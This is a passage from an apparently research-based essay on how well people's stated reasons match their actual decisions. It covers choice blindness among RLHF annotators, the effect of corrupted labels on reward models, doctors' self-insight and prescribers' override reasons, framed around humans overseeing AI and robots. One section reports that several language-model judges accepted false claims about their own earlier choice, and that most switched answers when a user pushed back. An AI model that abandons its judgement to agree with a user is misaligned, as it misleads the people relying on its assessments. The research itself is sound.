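| Jam | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | 14% | 32% |
| Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Moral issues in the news | 49% | 50% |

The last column uses a generous definition of noticing the swap. It includes cases where the shoppers didn't object but remarked that the jam or tea seemed stronger, weaker or sweeter the second time.

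### Swapped judgements of AI answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a chatbot partly on human comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these choices so that it learns to score answers as annotators would, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were secretly swapped.

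The 50 annotators, recruited through the online platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public dataset. After ten of the comparisons, they saw a page with a single answer, described as the one they had selected as better, and a question asking why they had selected it. On four of these ten pages, the answer was the one they had rejected. The pages did not label the answer A or B or show the other answer.

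Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 annotators never objected. One annotator compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one about the planet Venus. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet. The annotator praised this answer as "specific and accurate" for saying that Lucifer was the brightest object after the moon and the sun.

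That annotator was confabulating, or at least looked very much like it, but many of the others were not. Wu sorted the 200 justifications by which answer they described:

| Justification | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Fits the answer really chosen | 69 | 34.5% | Praises details about Columbus that only the chosen answer gave |
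| Fits the swapped answer | 42 | 21% | Praises a list of steps that only the swapped answer had |
| Too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Although 91% of the 200 swaps passed without objection, a smaller share of the reasons were confabulated. Among the undetected swaps, 111 justifications had content that could be traced to one answer or the other. Of these, 42 (38%) fitted the swapped-in answer, and 69 described the original answer, which was no longer on the screen. The other justifications for undetected swaps were too vague to classify. The share of all swaps that led to confabulated reasons is 21% if none of the vague justifications are counted and 56.5% if all of them are.

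An annotator who recalls that the chosen answer included more about Columbus has remembered its content, but may not know whether that content decided the choice. Some of the 42 may have taken "why?" as a request to say something good about the answer in front of them, as Swati may have done with her stockings.

An earlier study of pensions and investments also found that many people who did not flag a swap still explained their original choice. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) report that 62% of the responses that did not flag a swap kept to the person's first preference, while 20% implied a real change. The corresponding figures for the AI annotators are 38% and 23%.

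The exact split in Wu's data is uncertain because language models did most of the coding. Deciding whether an annotator had objected was easy, and two models agreed on every case, but tracing the content of the justifications was harder. Four models made a first pass, with a manual check, and three more then audited the justifications that seemed to fit the swapped answer. The audit moved 13 justifications to a different category, which is a lot compared with a final count of 42. The display also made swaps harder to catch than they might be in professional annotation, where tools often keep both answers on the screen.

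### Language models as judges

Developers can also use language models in place of annotators, so Wu tried a version of the swap on 15 models. Each model compared two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then thanked it for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to say more. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4% to 33% of the time.

The comparison with people is loose, because a model's first reply was still in the text it was processing, whereas the annotators had to rely on memory. In another version, the models first gave their choice without reasons. Four of them then accepted the false claim significantly more often, one less often, and six still caught nearly every error. The acceptance rate for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

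Social pressure had a much larger effect. In a third version, the message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across the 13 models with usable data, the median switching rate was 91.4%. This failure differs from choice blindness, because a model can correctly register what it chose and still change its answer to agree with the user. All 15 models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

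### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Wu also measured how many wrong labels it takes to spoil a reward model. Such a model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*ᵥᵥ) − *r*(*x*, *y*ₗ))

Here *y*ᵥᵥ is the answer the annotator preferred, *y*ₗ is the one they rejected, and σ turns the difference between their scores, called the reward margin, into a probability. Two models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, learned from 160,800 comparisons in which a fixed share of the labels had been reversed at random. According to the fitted curves, the smaller model's average margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%.

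The standard check on a reward model is how often it scores the human-preferred answer higher, and this hardly changed. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%. Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the gap between the two measures. Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefer the first answer, and someone reverses a share *s* of the labels at random. The first answer will then appear to be preferred with probability

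*p*′ = ½ + (1 − 2*s*)(*p* − ½)

If 70% prefer the first answer and 30% of labels are reversed, *p*′ is 58%, so the first answer still wins, but by less. For close pairs, the ideal margin is multiplied by roughly 1 − 2*s*, so it halves when 25% of labels are reversed, which is between the two measured figures.

A smaller margin doesn't by itself change which answer ranks higher, but training is imperfect. The smaller model's preference flipped on 11% of test pairs when 10% of labels were reversed, and on 20% when 30% were reversed. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins flipped 40% of preferences, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins flipped 23%. Wu argues that annotators are most likely to miss swaps on close pairs, where wrong labels do the most damage. However, the experiment reversed every label in the close group, and an annotator who couldn't tell the answers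 apart would mislabel only about half of those pairs.

In a final test, the reward models picked the best of up to 64 chatbot answers to each of 200 prompts, and a model trained on the original labels graded the picks. Selection raised the grade by 0.335 when the labels were clean and by almost nothing when half were reversed, as expected, since reversing half the labels at random makes them no better than coin tosses. The corrupted models' own scores still rose as they had more answers to pick from, because the highest of a larger set of numbers tends to be higher whatever the numbers measure. An engineer who watched only those scores would wrongly conclude that the answers were improving.

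These results do not show that human annotation is close to the danger level. In the human experiment, each swap came after the annotator had chosen, so missing it did not make the original label wrong. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for labels and can't be compared with the 16% or the 33%. A comparable figure would require the same people to judge the same pairs twice, which Wu leaves to future work. The annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But people with firm but different tastes would also disagree, so the low agreement doesn't show that any one annotator would change their mind.

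A missed swap would more directly harm a system that trains on written reasons. The system would learn from the 42 justifications that fitted the wrong answer, and so associate one answer's merits with a preference for the other.

### People who notice and say nothing

Some people notice a swap but don't object to it. In Wu's experiment, 40% of the annotators showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine people described the manipulation in the questionnaire although they had not objected to any of the swaps.

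*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested directly for such covert detection. Its 41 participants saw 30 pairs of colour photographs and guessed which photograph in each pair had scored higher in a competition. Eight times, the computer then displayed the photograph they had not chosen, for five seconds, before asking them to explain their choice. Participants reported 56% of these swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30. They marked 115 of the 138 swaps they had not clearly reported (83%) and wrongly marked about 3% of the other pairs.

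Ten participants had reported no swaps at the time. Nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing whatever picture was on the screen. If their accounts are right, those eight knew they were defending a choice they had not made, so they were not confabulating.

The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, a setup closer to the original card trick. Participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time, but later marked only 20 of the 68 they had not reported (29%), compared with about 9% of the pairs without a swap. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had covertly detected 65.5% of unreported swaps, but the results for photographs and faces differed greatly. The marking test is also imperfect, because participants already knew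 about the trick and could have worked out some answers from which picture they would have preferred. On the other hand, unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so some people may have noticed a swap and then forgotten it.

The researchers also measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In both experiments the pupils widened after swaps, including swaps that people did not report at the time. Grassi and colleagues take this as objective evidence that people had noticed. But in the experiment with faces, the pupils also widened after swaps that people neither reported nor marked later. The pupil data don't show whether those people had noticed and forgotten, or whether pupils can respond to a mismatch that the person is not aware of.

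The studies may disagree partly because they count detections differently. Grassi and colleagues counted an explanation as a report of the swap if it clearly referred to the original picture, even if the person did not complain. Under a similar rule, some or all of the AI annotators' 69 justifications that fitted the chosen answer would count as detections, and the detection rate could rise from 9% to as much as 43.5%.

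### Why people might not object

People may stay silent about a swap because they trust the experimenter more than their own memory. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* by making the experimenter look incompetent. They had 77 students choose between faces on a computer and swapped the chosen face on trials 7, 10 and 14. After trial 8, some students saw a fake Windows error and went for help. An actor playing a researcher then either fixed the problem confidently or showed that he didn't know how. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher said they had chosen the other face, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error.

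In a second experiment, the same actor posed as a participant in the waiting room and either praised or disparaged the laboratory. On the first swap, 25% of the students who had heard the disparaging remarks objected, and none of the others did. The difference had disappeared by the third swap. A larger online experiment, which used only a welcome message to suggest competence or inexperience, also found an effect only on the first swap.

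Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a vague sense that something is wrong, and that people object only when this sense passes a threshold. Someone who expects mistakes would have a lower threshold. In the second and third experiments, participants who had reason to doubt the researchers also objected slightly more often when there had been no swap, which fits this account. But more than half of the students failed to object even right after the incompetent repair, so trust in the experimenter explains only part of the effect.

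Other evidence counts against a purely social explanation. In the studies that Marchant and colleagues review, people who score high on questionnaires about compliance, or about wanting to look good, are not reliably worse at catching swaps. In *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*, Remington, White and colleagues (2024) compared 16 autistic adults, whom they expected to be less susceptible to social demands, with 21 others. A sample of 37 people is too small to rule out a moderate effect, although Wu cites the comparison as ruling out social demands as the explanation.

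### When the preference is weak

A person who barely prefers one option has little to remember and little reason to object to a swap. In the photograph experiment, one participant said, "I thought the images were similar, so I just selected one." Participants in both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments reported more swaps when they had been confident in their choice. Grassi and colleagues also cite research in which children choosing among familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of swaps. Other studies they cite, including *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), found that people were more likely to notice swaps on subjects they had strong attitudes towards.

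Weak preferences can't explain every missed swap, since people in the moral survey missed almost a third of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. But weak preferences may explain much of the low detection rate among the AI annotators, who were comparing unfamiliar and often mediocre texts they had no stake in. An overseer who slams on the brakes, by contrast, would probably notice if someone later claimed that the car had braked by itself. An overseer who approves or rejects hundreds of small robot movements in an afternoon is more like an annotator. If they were then asked why they had rejected a movement, and the logging software displayed the wrong clip, they might well give a reason for rejecting the movement shown.

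How often people notice a swap also depends on how the experimenter asks about the choice. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Petitmengin and colleagues in which people caught 33% of swaps under the usual procedure and 80% when the experimenters added a guided interview about the choice. Many people who would normally miss a swap evidently remember something about their choice but need help to use that memory.

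### Reasons for real choices

To notice a swap, people must remember what they chose, which is different from knowing why they chose it. Someone could know what attracted them to a face but soon forget which face it was, or notice every swap without knowing what had attracted them.

Reasons for swapped and real choices looked so alike that Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm. The similarity means that a listener can't use fluency, detail or confidence to tell whether a reason is grounded. But the reasons could also look alike if most reasons for real choices were accurate and people were simply good at improvising. The comparison shows that people can give fluent reasons for a choice they did not make, but it doesn't show how often their reasons for real choices are false.

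There is some reason to expect fewer errors when people explain their real choices. If someone picked a face for its smile, they can normally still see the smile when they explain the choice, and may mention it even if they are only describing what they see. A swap takes the smile away. This advantage disappears when what people are shown never included the thing that mattered. Suppose the safety driver who braked at the sound of children watches a silent recording of the correct street. No one has swapped anything, and the driver would rightly recognize the braking as their own, but might still say they braked because the car was going too fast.

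## Comparing reported reasons with weights fitted to behaviour

Researchers fit the weights to choices a person really made, so they don't have to plant a cause or swap anything. An overseer who has stopped a robot two hundred times has already supplied most of the data, and researchers need only ask the overseer how much each factor mattered.

### From decisions to weights

Suppose someone is choosing between two rented homes, A and B, which differ in size, kitchen quality and so on. A common model of the choice is

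P(choose A) = σ(Σ *w*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ))

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two homes' scores on attribute *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight the person gives to that attribute, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns the total into the probability of choosing home A. For example, the weights might be 3 for size and 1 for the kitchen, and home A might score 0.6 higher on size and 0.8 lower on its kitchen. The total is then 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1, so the person will choose A about 73% of the time. In practice the researcher knows the scores and the choices but not the weights, so a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

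An overseer chooses between stopping the robot and letting it carry on, so the model becomes

P(stop) = σ(*w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is the strength of cue *i* and *w*₀ reflects how readily the overseer stops the robot when every cue is at zero. Imagine a warehouse robot and three cues: how close it is to a person, how fast it is moving, and how long it has been stalled. Each cue runs from 0 to 1. After fitting the model and rescaling the weights, the researcher asks the overseer how much each cue mattered.

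| Cue | Fitted weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance (1 = closest) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Speed | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Stall time | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The overseer names the top cue correctly. But the usual measure of agreement is the correlation between the two columns, and with *v*ᵢ for the reported weights and bars for averages, it is

*r* = Σ(*w*ᵢ − *w̄*)(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*) / √(Σ(*w*ᵢ − *w̄*)² × Σ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²) = 0.017 / 0.226 ≈ 0.07

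This is close to zero because the overseer credited speed with much of the influence that stall time actually had. A robot that learned from the reported weights would slow down but keep stalling.

With only three cues, *r* can also change a lot when a single weight changes. If the overseer had given stall time a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.1, *r* would have risen to 0.42. It measures only the pattern of the weights, so someone who reported half of every fitted weight would score 1.

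Fitted weights are a good guide to each cue's influence on the overseer only if the cues vary separately. If the robot always slows down near people, the record contains few fast approaches, and it is hard to tell whether closeness or speed made the overseer act. Most researchers therefore invent cases that combine the cues more or less at random.

The fitted and reported weights also both contain error. People decide inconsistently, which adds noise to the fitted weights, and they use rating scales imprecisely, which adds noise to the reported ones. If 80% of the variation in the fitted weights and 70% of the variation in the reported weights is real, the expected correlation between them is only √(0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.75, even for someone with perfect self-knowledge.

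### Doctors who overestimated what they used

Psychologists have made this comparison since the 1960s, calling it judgement analysis, and many of their participants have been doctors. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, studied 35 family doctors around Plymouth in England. Each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients on a computer and marked how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The computer described every patient by the same 13 cues, including cholesterol level, smoking and family history. Afterwards, an interviewer asked each doctor how much each cue had affected their decisions, from 0 to 10, and in which direction.

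| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors for whom it detectably did (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew these risk factors were medically relevant but found it too hard to weigh so many at once. The doctors were usually right when they said they had not used a cue, but not reliably right when they said they had.

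The right-hand column probably makes the doctors' reports look less accurate than they were. It counts only statistically significant weights, and small influences are hard to detect in 130 cases. If the fitted model explains half the variation in a doctor's ratings, a cue needs a standardized weight of about 0.13 to count. The average weight for family history was 0.06, so some of the doctors who claimed to use it may well have used it a little and been wrong only about how much.

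It is more surprising that "I didn't use it" was reliable, because people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments wrongly denied that position had influenced their choices. The difference may lie in the cues, since the doctors were looking at a list of plausible factors that they had read 130 times and that had not been chosen because people would overlook them.

The doctors did not simply give the answers that sounded best, either. Nineteen said they were less likely to treat smokers, although smoking adds to the risk of heart disease, and 11 of them detectably were. Some argued that the drug would be wasted on a smoker, and others that withholding it might persuade the patient to quit. A common view was, in effect, that there was no point in helping people who wouldn't help themselves. Doctors who only wanted to look good would probably not have admitted this.

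### Earlier evidence of poor self-insight

These doctors fit a pattern that *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) traces through some thirty years of research. In 1971 Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein pointed out that people tend to overrate minor cues and underrate the few major ones. In a 1970 experiment by Summers and colleagues, 98% of participants said they had used all four available cues, but only 26% had. Reported weights are sometimes too inaccurate to be useful for prediction. When Kirwan and colleagues tried to predict 89 physicians' judgements from their reported weights, giving every cue equal weight would have worked better for 49 of them.

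However, the correlations vary widely. In 1989, Reilly and Doherty had students assess jobs. Reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.20 on average when the students gave their weights before the task, and at 0.44 when they gave them afterwards. The students had evidently learned something from doing the task, whether by introspection or by watching themselves. Three years later, the same researchers had students assess possible roommates, and the best group averaged about 0.73. In a study by Luckett and Hirst, the group averages ranged from 0.76 to 0.86. Harries describes the typical level of insight as moderate.

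One explanation is that people know what they looked at and mistake it for what influenced them. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 30 family doctors chose which pieces of information to see before deciding whether to prescribe. The importance they gave each item resembled how often they had looked at it, but not how much it had affected their decisions. For example, a doctor might check the family history every time but base the decision on cholesterol alone.

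Something similar could easily happen to a person supervising a robot. A supervisor who says "I was watching its speed" may accurately remember where their attention was, even if the robot's stalling prompted every stop.

In another experiment in the same paper, 32 doctors tried to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognizing the weights they had reported than the weights fitted to their behaviour. So the reported weights do not seem to reflect a clear idea the doctors already had of how they decide.

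### Choosing a school

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, continued this kind of work with newer statistics, asking whether parents understand what drives their choice of school. They quote a typical range of 0.40 to 0.70 for correlations between weights obtained by different methods, such as self-report and fitting to behaviour. This range is a rough benchmark, because the studies behind it covered different subjects and tested whether methods of measuring preferences agree, which is not quite the same as testing self-knowledge.

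In Cash and Oppenheimer's own experiments, people made 14 choices, each among three imaginary high schools. Most participants saw seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test score. Participants then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these percentages and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.45 to 0.54, depending on the experiment. Answers about how important each attribute was to them had lower average correlations, from 0.34 to 0.40. The difference wasn't statistically significant in any single experiment, but it went the same way in all of them. The correlations were no higher for parents of teenagers than for a general sample.

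To see what perfect self-knowledge would look like, the researchers simulated people who chose strictly according to the weights that the real participants had reported. The correlations for these simulated choosers averaged only 0.69 to 0.79. Those for real participants were clearly lower, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because the simulated choosers always took the school with the highest total. Real people are inconsistent, which lowers the correlation even when self-knowledge is perfect.

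Reported weights that correlate only moderately with fitted weights may still predict most of the same decisions. Cash and Oppenheimer used each set of weights to work out which school each person would have picked, and the two sets led to different schools in only 16% to 21% of cases. For a robot, though, it would matter a lot which cases those were.

In one experiment, some people also saw an overall grade for each school from a fictitious ratings website. The grade accounted for 12% to 17% of the total fitted weight, on average, but people reported only 6% to 12%. An overseer who sees a single risk score might underestimate their reliance on it in the same way.

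### A hundred choices between homes and films

The most favourable evidence about self-knowledge comes from Morris and colleagues, who ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In the first three studies, participants made 100 choices between two options, each described by nine attributes in a table. Two used imaginary homes to rent. The third used real films, which viewers had rated for qualities such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants later had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. Participants had to wait seven seconds before making each choice.

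Earlier researchers usually assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes, but Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might decide on a single attribute, count every attribute they cared about equally, or consider only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. Combining these shortcuts, or using none of them, gives six possible methods. The researchers averaged each person's weights across the methods according to how well each method fitted that person's choices. Full weighted addition best described only 40% of participants.

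After the last choice, people reported their weights and said whether they had used each shortcut. The researchers then calculated a correlation across the nine attributes for each person.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
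| Named their full method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and they could get a near-perfect score just by naming it. The second row excludes them, and the averages fall only slightly. People could also score well by knowing which attributes they ignored. The third row removes most of that advantage. The correlations for homes remain high, but those for films drop more than those for homes.

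People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Their success rate in identifying the right method was 35% to 47%, well above the about 17% expected from guessing, but more than half of the participants still got at least one of the three shortcuts wrong.

Before publishing, Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The experts expected an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average guess of 0.32. The experts' average prediction for naming the full method was 36%, which was almost exactly right.

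Averages hide large differences between people, whose accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers found no trait that predicted accuracy. They tested reasoning ability, experience of renting homes or choosing films, and questionnaires on which people rated their own insight. An overseer's claim to know their own mind is therefore no reason to trust their reported reasons more. Some of the variation is noise, because a correlation across nine attributes is only a rough measure of one person's accuracy.

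### Matched observers

Accurate reports don't prove introspection, because someone who keeps choosing the bigger home can notice the pattern and report that size matters, as any observer could. In their last two studies, Morris and colleagues used matched observers to measure how accurately people can infer reasons from choices alone. Each observer watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, clicked the option that participant had chosen each time, and then answered the same questions about how that person had decided. Observers earned a bonus that rose with their accuracy, which the original participants had not been offered.

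| | People who made the choices | Matched observers |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | about 0.63 |
| Films | 0.57 | about 0.32 |

The people who made the choices did better than the observers on both tasks and were more likely to name the full method correctly. That meets Nisbett and Wilson's strict standard for awareness. The study is also a stronger test than their study of job applicants, because these observers saw the actual choices instead of a general description of the situation, and the researchers scored each person separately.

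The advantage might still come from private knowledge other than introspection. A participant may remember hating a small flat and conclude that size must have mattered. If so, people with more experience of renting should have been more accurate, but they weren't. One might also expect observers to do better when they resembled the person they were watching in age, background and so on, but resemblance made no difference. Morris and colleagues accept that these results don't settle the matter. They propose using a subtle visual cue to change people's weights in a way that nobody would predict, then testing whether people can report the change. None of their five studies tested this.

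For homes, observers who were strangers to the participants and had only the record of their choices recovered a good part of what the participants knew about themselves. An engineer who wants to know why an overseer keeps stopping a robot could therefore learn something by showing the log to a colleague, but the results for films suggest that the colleague would sometimes be a poor substitute for the overseer.

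### Why the older studies found less insight

Morris and colleagues argue that earlier research misjudged people by assuming a single decision rule. For example, an overseer might stop a robot when at least two of three things are true: it is within a metre of someone, it is moving faster than walking pace, or it has stalled for over five seconds. She reports, correctly, that all three count equally. If the robot rarely stalls for that long, stall time will explain little of the variation in her decisions, and a standard regression will give it a small weight. Her report will then wrongly appear to overrate stall time.

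This can't be the whole explanation. Harries tested whether the statistical model produced the doctors' apparent lack of insight and concluded that it did not. She also notes that models built from people's own, more complicated accounts of their rules have generally predicted their judgements less well than simple fitted weights.

The tasks also differed. The doctors had 13 cues and a profession that expects them to consider all of them, which gives them a reason to report using more cues than they did. Choosing a home from a table is new to most people and has no correct answer, and many participants made it simpler still by following one attribute. Fewer participants did this when choosing films, and the average fell to 0.57, in the middle of the older benchmark.

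Some of the disagreement may come only from how the correlations were calculated. Morris and colleagues correlated each person's reported and fitted weights across nine attributes, while Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time and correlated across people. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose three overseers have fitted weights for distance of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 but report 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. All three have fitted weights of 0.1 for both speed and stall time, and report them accurately. Each overseer's own correlation is 1, because the reported weights follow the same pattern as the fitted ones. For distance, the correlation across the three people is −1, because the higher an overseer's fitted weight, the lower the weight they report. The first correlation measures how well people know what matters most to them, and the second measures how well they know how they differ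 from others, so the 0.80 for homes and the 0.54 for schools are not directly comparable.

How researchers select participants can also affect the result. Morris and colleagues excluded 16% to 22% of participants in their first three studies. Most of their criteria concerned inattention, but one was giving incoherent answers about whether an attribute counted for or against an option. Excluding these people is sensible if they misunderstood the question, but it raises the average if some of them didn't know the answer. The researchers regard their figures as lower bounds, arguing that any flaw in the model adds noise, but this exclusion has the opposite effect.

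### From tables of homes to a moving robot

Even if the figures for homes are right, there is reason to expect overseers to report their reasons less accurately. The participants saw all nine attributes listed by name and had nothing else to react to, so they knew what could have influenced them. An overseer watching a robot arm has to pick the relevant factors out of a continuous scene. Morris and colleagues themselves think that influences may be harder to notice when the attributes aren't listed.

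Changing how people receive information can also change how much weight they give each cue. Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, had 34 experienced nurses and 63 students judge whether patients were at risk of getting worse. They judged 25 cases on paper, then the same 25 simulated with a computerized manikin and a bedside monitor. The best single predictor of their judgements was heart rate on paper and breathing rate with the manikin. Experienced nurses gave breathing rate less weight than students did on paper, but this difference disappeared with the manikin. The overall patterns were similar, and since everyone did the paper version first, practice may account for part of the change. Still, the weights an overseer uses on written scenarios may differ from those they use when supervising in practice.

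The participants also had at least seven seconds for each choice and were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing, while a safety driver may have less than one second and has to pay attention to the road.

Hidden cues can also make an accurate report look wrong. If a model fitted to camera data attributes the effect of the children's shouting to nearby hedges, a driver who truthfully says that hedges don't matter will appear to lack insight. In the experiments with homes, the table contained all the information about each option.

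People may also answer about a different decision from the one they made. Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, asked 28 Irish family doctors to judge 34 versions of a patient with back pain, using five cues. When the doctors rated how serious the case was now, half gave the most weight to current pain, and none gave the most weight to the patient's motivation. When they rated the same patient's risk of future disability, 39% gave the most weight to motivation. Similarly, an overseer asked "what matters to you when you watch the robot?" may say what he thinks makes a robot dangerous, which could differ from what makes him stop it.

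The biggest gap is between a policy and a single act. All these correlations concern what influenced a person over dozens of decisions, but an agent usually receives a reason for one intervention. In the warehouse example, the contribution of each cue to a particular stop is its weight multiplied by its strength at that moment. Take a stop at which the robot was far from anyone (0.1), moving slowly (0.2) and had been stalled for a long time (0.9). The contributions are

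- distance: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- speed: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- stall time: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

"I stop it when it gets too close to people" is a fair description of this overseer's policy, since distance has the largest weight, but it is not the reason for this stop. An overseer who knew their own weights perfectly could still make this mistake by giving their usual reason for an unusual case.

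## Reasons recorded when doctors and judges override computer advice

Hospitals keep the largest records of people overruling a machine and saying why. Prescribing software checks each new order against the patient's other drugs and known allergies, and shows an alert if it finds a problem. The doctor can usually override the alert, and many systems then ask for a reason. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports 2.8 million overrides of drug-interaction alerts at ten American sites in 2016. Staff gave a reason for 2 million of them. Courts keep similar but smaller records of judges rejecting a computer's advice about whom to release before trial.

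A person overseeing a robot stops an action the robot has proposed, whereas a doctor acts first and then dismisses the software's alert. Doctors may often override an alert because they had already decided to prescribe and saw nothing in it to change their minds, but they are expected to enter a more respectable reason on the form.

### Promises and facts on the override screen

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied one such form in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals. For the most dangerous drug combinations, the software made the prescriber stop one of the drugs. For combinations likely to cause serious injury, the prescriber could cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, they had to choose one of five reasons. In short form, these were:

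- Will monitor (the prescriber will follow the alert's advice on watching the patient)
- Will adjust dose (the prescriber will change the dose in line with the alert)
- Already tolerated (the patient has taken the two drugs together without trouble)
- No alternative (nothing else would be a reasonable substitute)
- Other (with a box for an explanation)

The first two options are promises about what the prescriber will do, while the third is a claim about the patient's history. Slight and colleagues checked these reasons against patients' charts. They took the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often over three years and randomly drew eight overrides from each, 496 in all. They judged 338 (68%) appropriate, meaning roughly that the combination was acceptable for that patient, and followed those up.

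The follow-up checked for the evidence each reason implied. For "will monitor", the prescriber had to have ordered the right test within three days for the drug methotrexate, or within three weeks for the blood-clotting test used with warfarin. For "already tolerated", the patient had to have taken the more recently started drug for five half-lives, a half-life being the time the body takes to clear half of a dose.

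| Stated reason | Overrides followed up | Evidence found in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Already tolerated | 78 | 63 (80.8%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 70 (87.5%) |
| All, including rarer answers | 338 | 214 (63.3%) |

According to the paper's abstract, no evidence confirmed the "already tolerated" claims, but its results section reports 63 cases in which the chart supported them.

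Prescribers were much more reliable about the past than about the future, but the two figures measure different things. "Already tolerated" is true or false when the prescriber clicks on it, whereas a prescriber may sincerely click "will monitor" and then forget to do it. Forgetting should have been less of a problem here than in most hospitals, since the software let prescribers order tests during the override. Of the ten sites that Wright and colleagues studied, only one had built precautions into its alerts, and only for a few drug combinations. At the other nine, prescribers had to order the tests separately.

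Some of the 43 tests may have had nothing to do with the prescriber's promise, because many people on warfarin have regular blood tests anyway. If 30% of the 121 patients would have had a test in time whatever reason their prescriber clicked, the promise accounts for only about 7 of the 43. The natural comparison is the testing rate among similar patients whose prescribers gave other reasons, but the paper doesn't report it.

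Charts supported the stated reason for 67 of 143 overrides by staff physicians (47%), 49 of 59 by nurses (83%) and 33 of 34 by medical assistants. There were only five medical assistants, and all 62 prescribers were in the study because they overrode so many alerts, so these figures may not hold for prescribers in general. The charts might also leave out any tests or earlier prescriptions that patients had outside the hospital group.

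In 47 of the 80 overrides marked "other" with no explanation, the patient had already been taking both drugs, so the prescriber could have chosen "already tolerated" from the menu, apparently truthfully. The reviewers inferred the 70 "potential reasons" themselves from the notes, where they found something that could justify the override, much as a matched observer would. These reasons show that the overrides were defensible, but not what the prescribers were thinking.

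Promises make up a large share of the override reasons that hospitals record. In Slight and colleagues' sample, doctors gave one of the two promises as their only reason for 61% of overrides. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), the same two promises accounted for 60% of 6,551 overrides at another hospital. A system that learned from these entries would mostly learn what doctors say they will do next.

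### When doctors call a warning inaccurate

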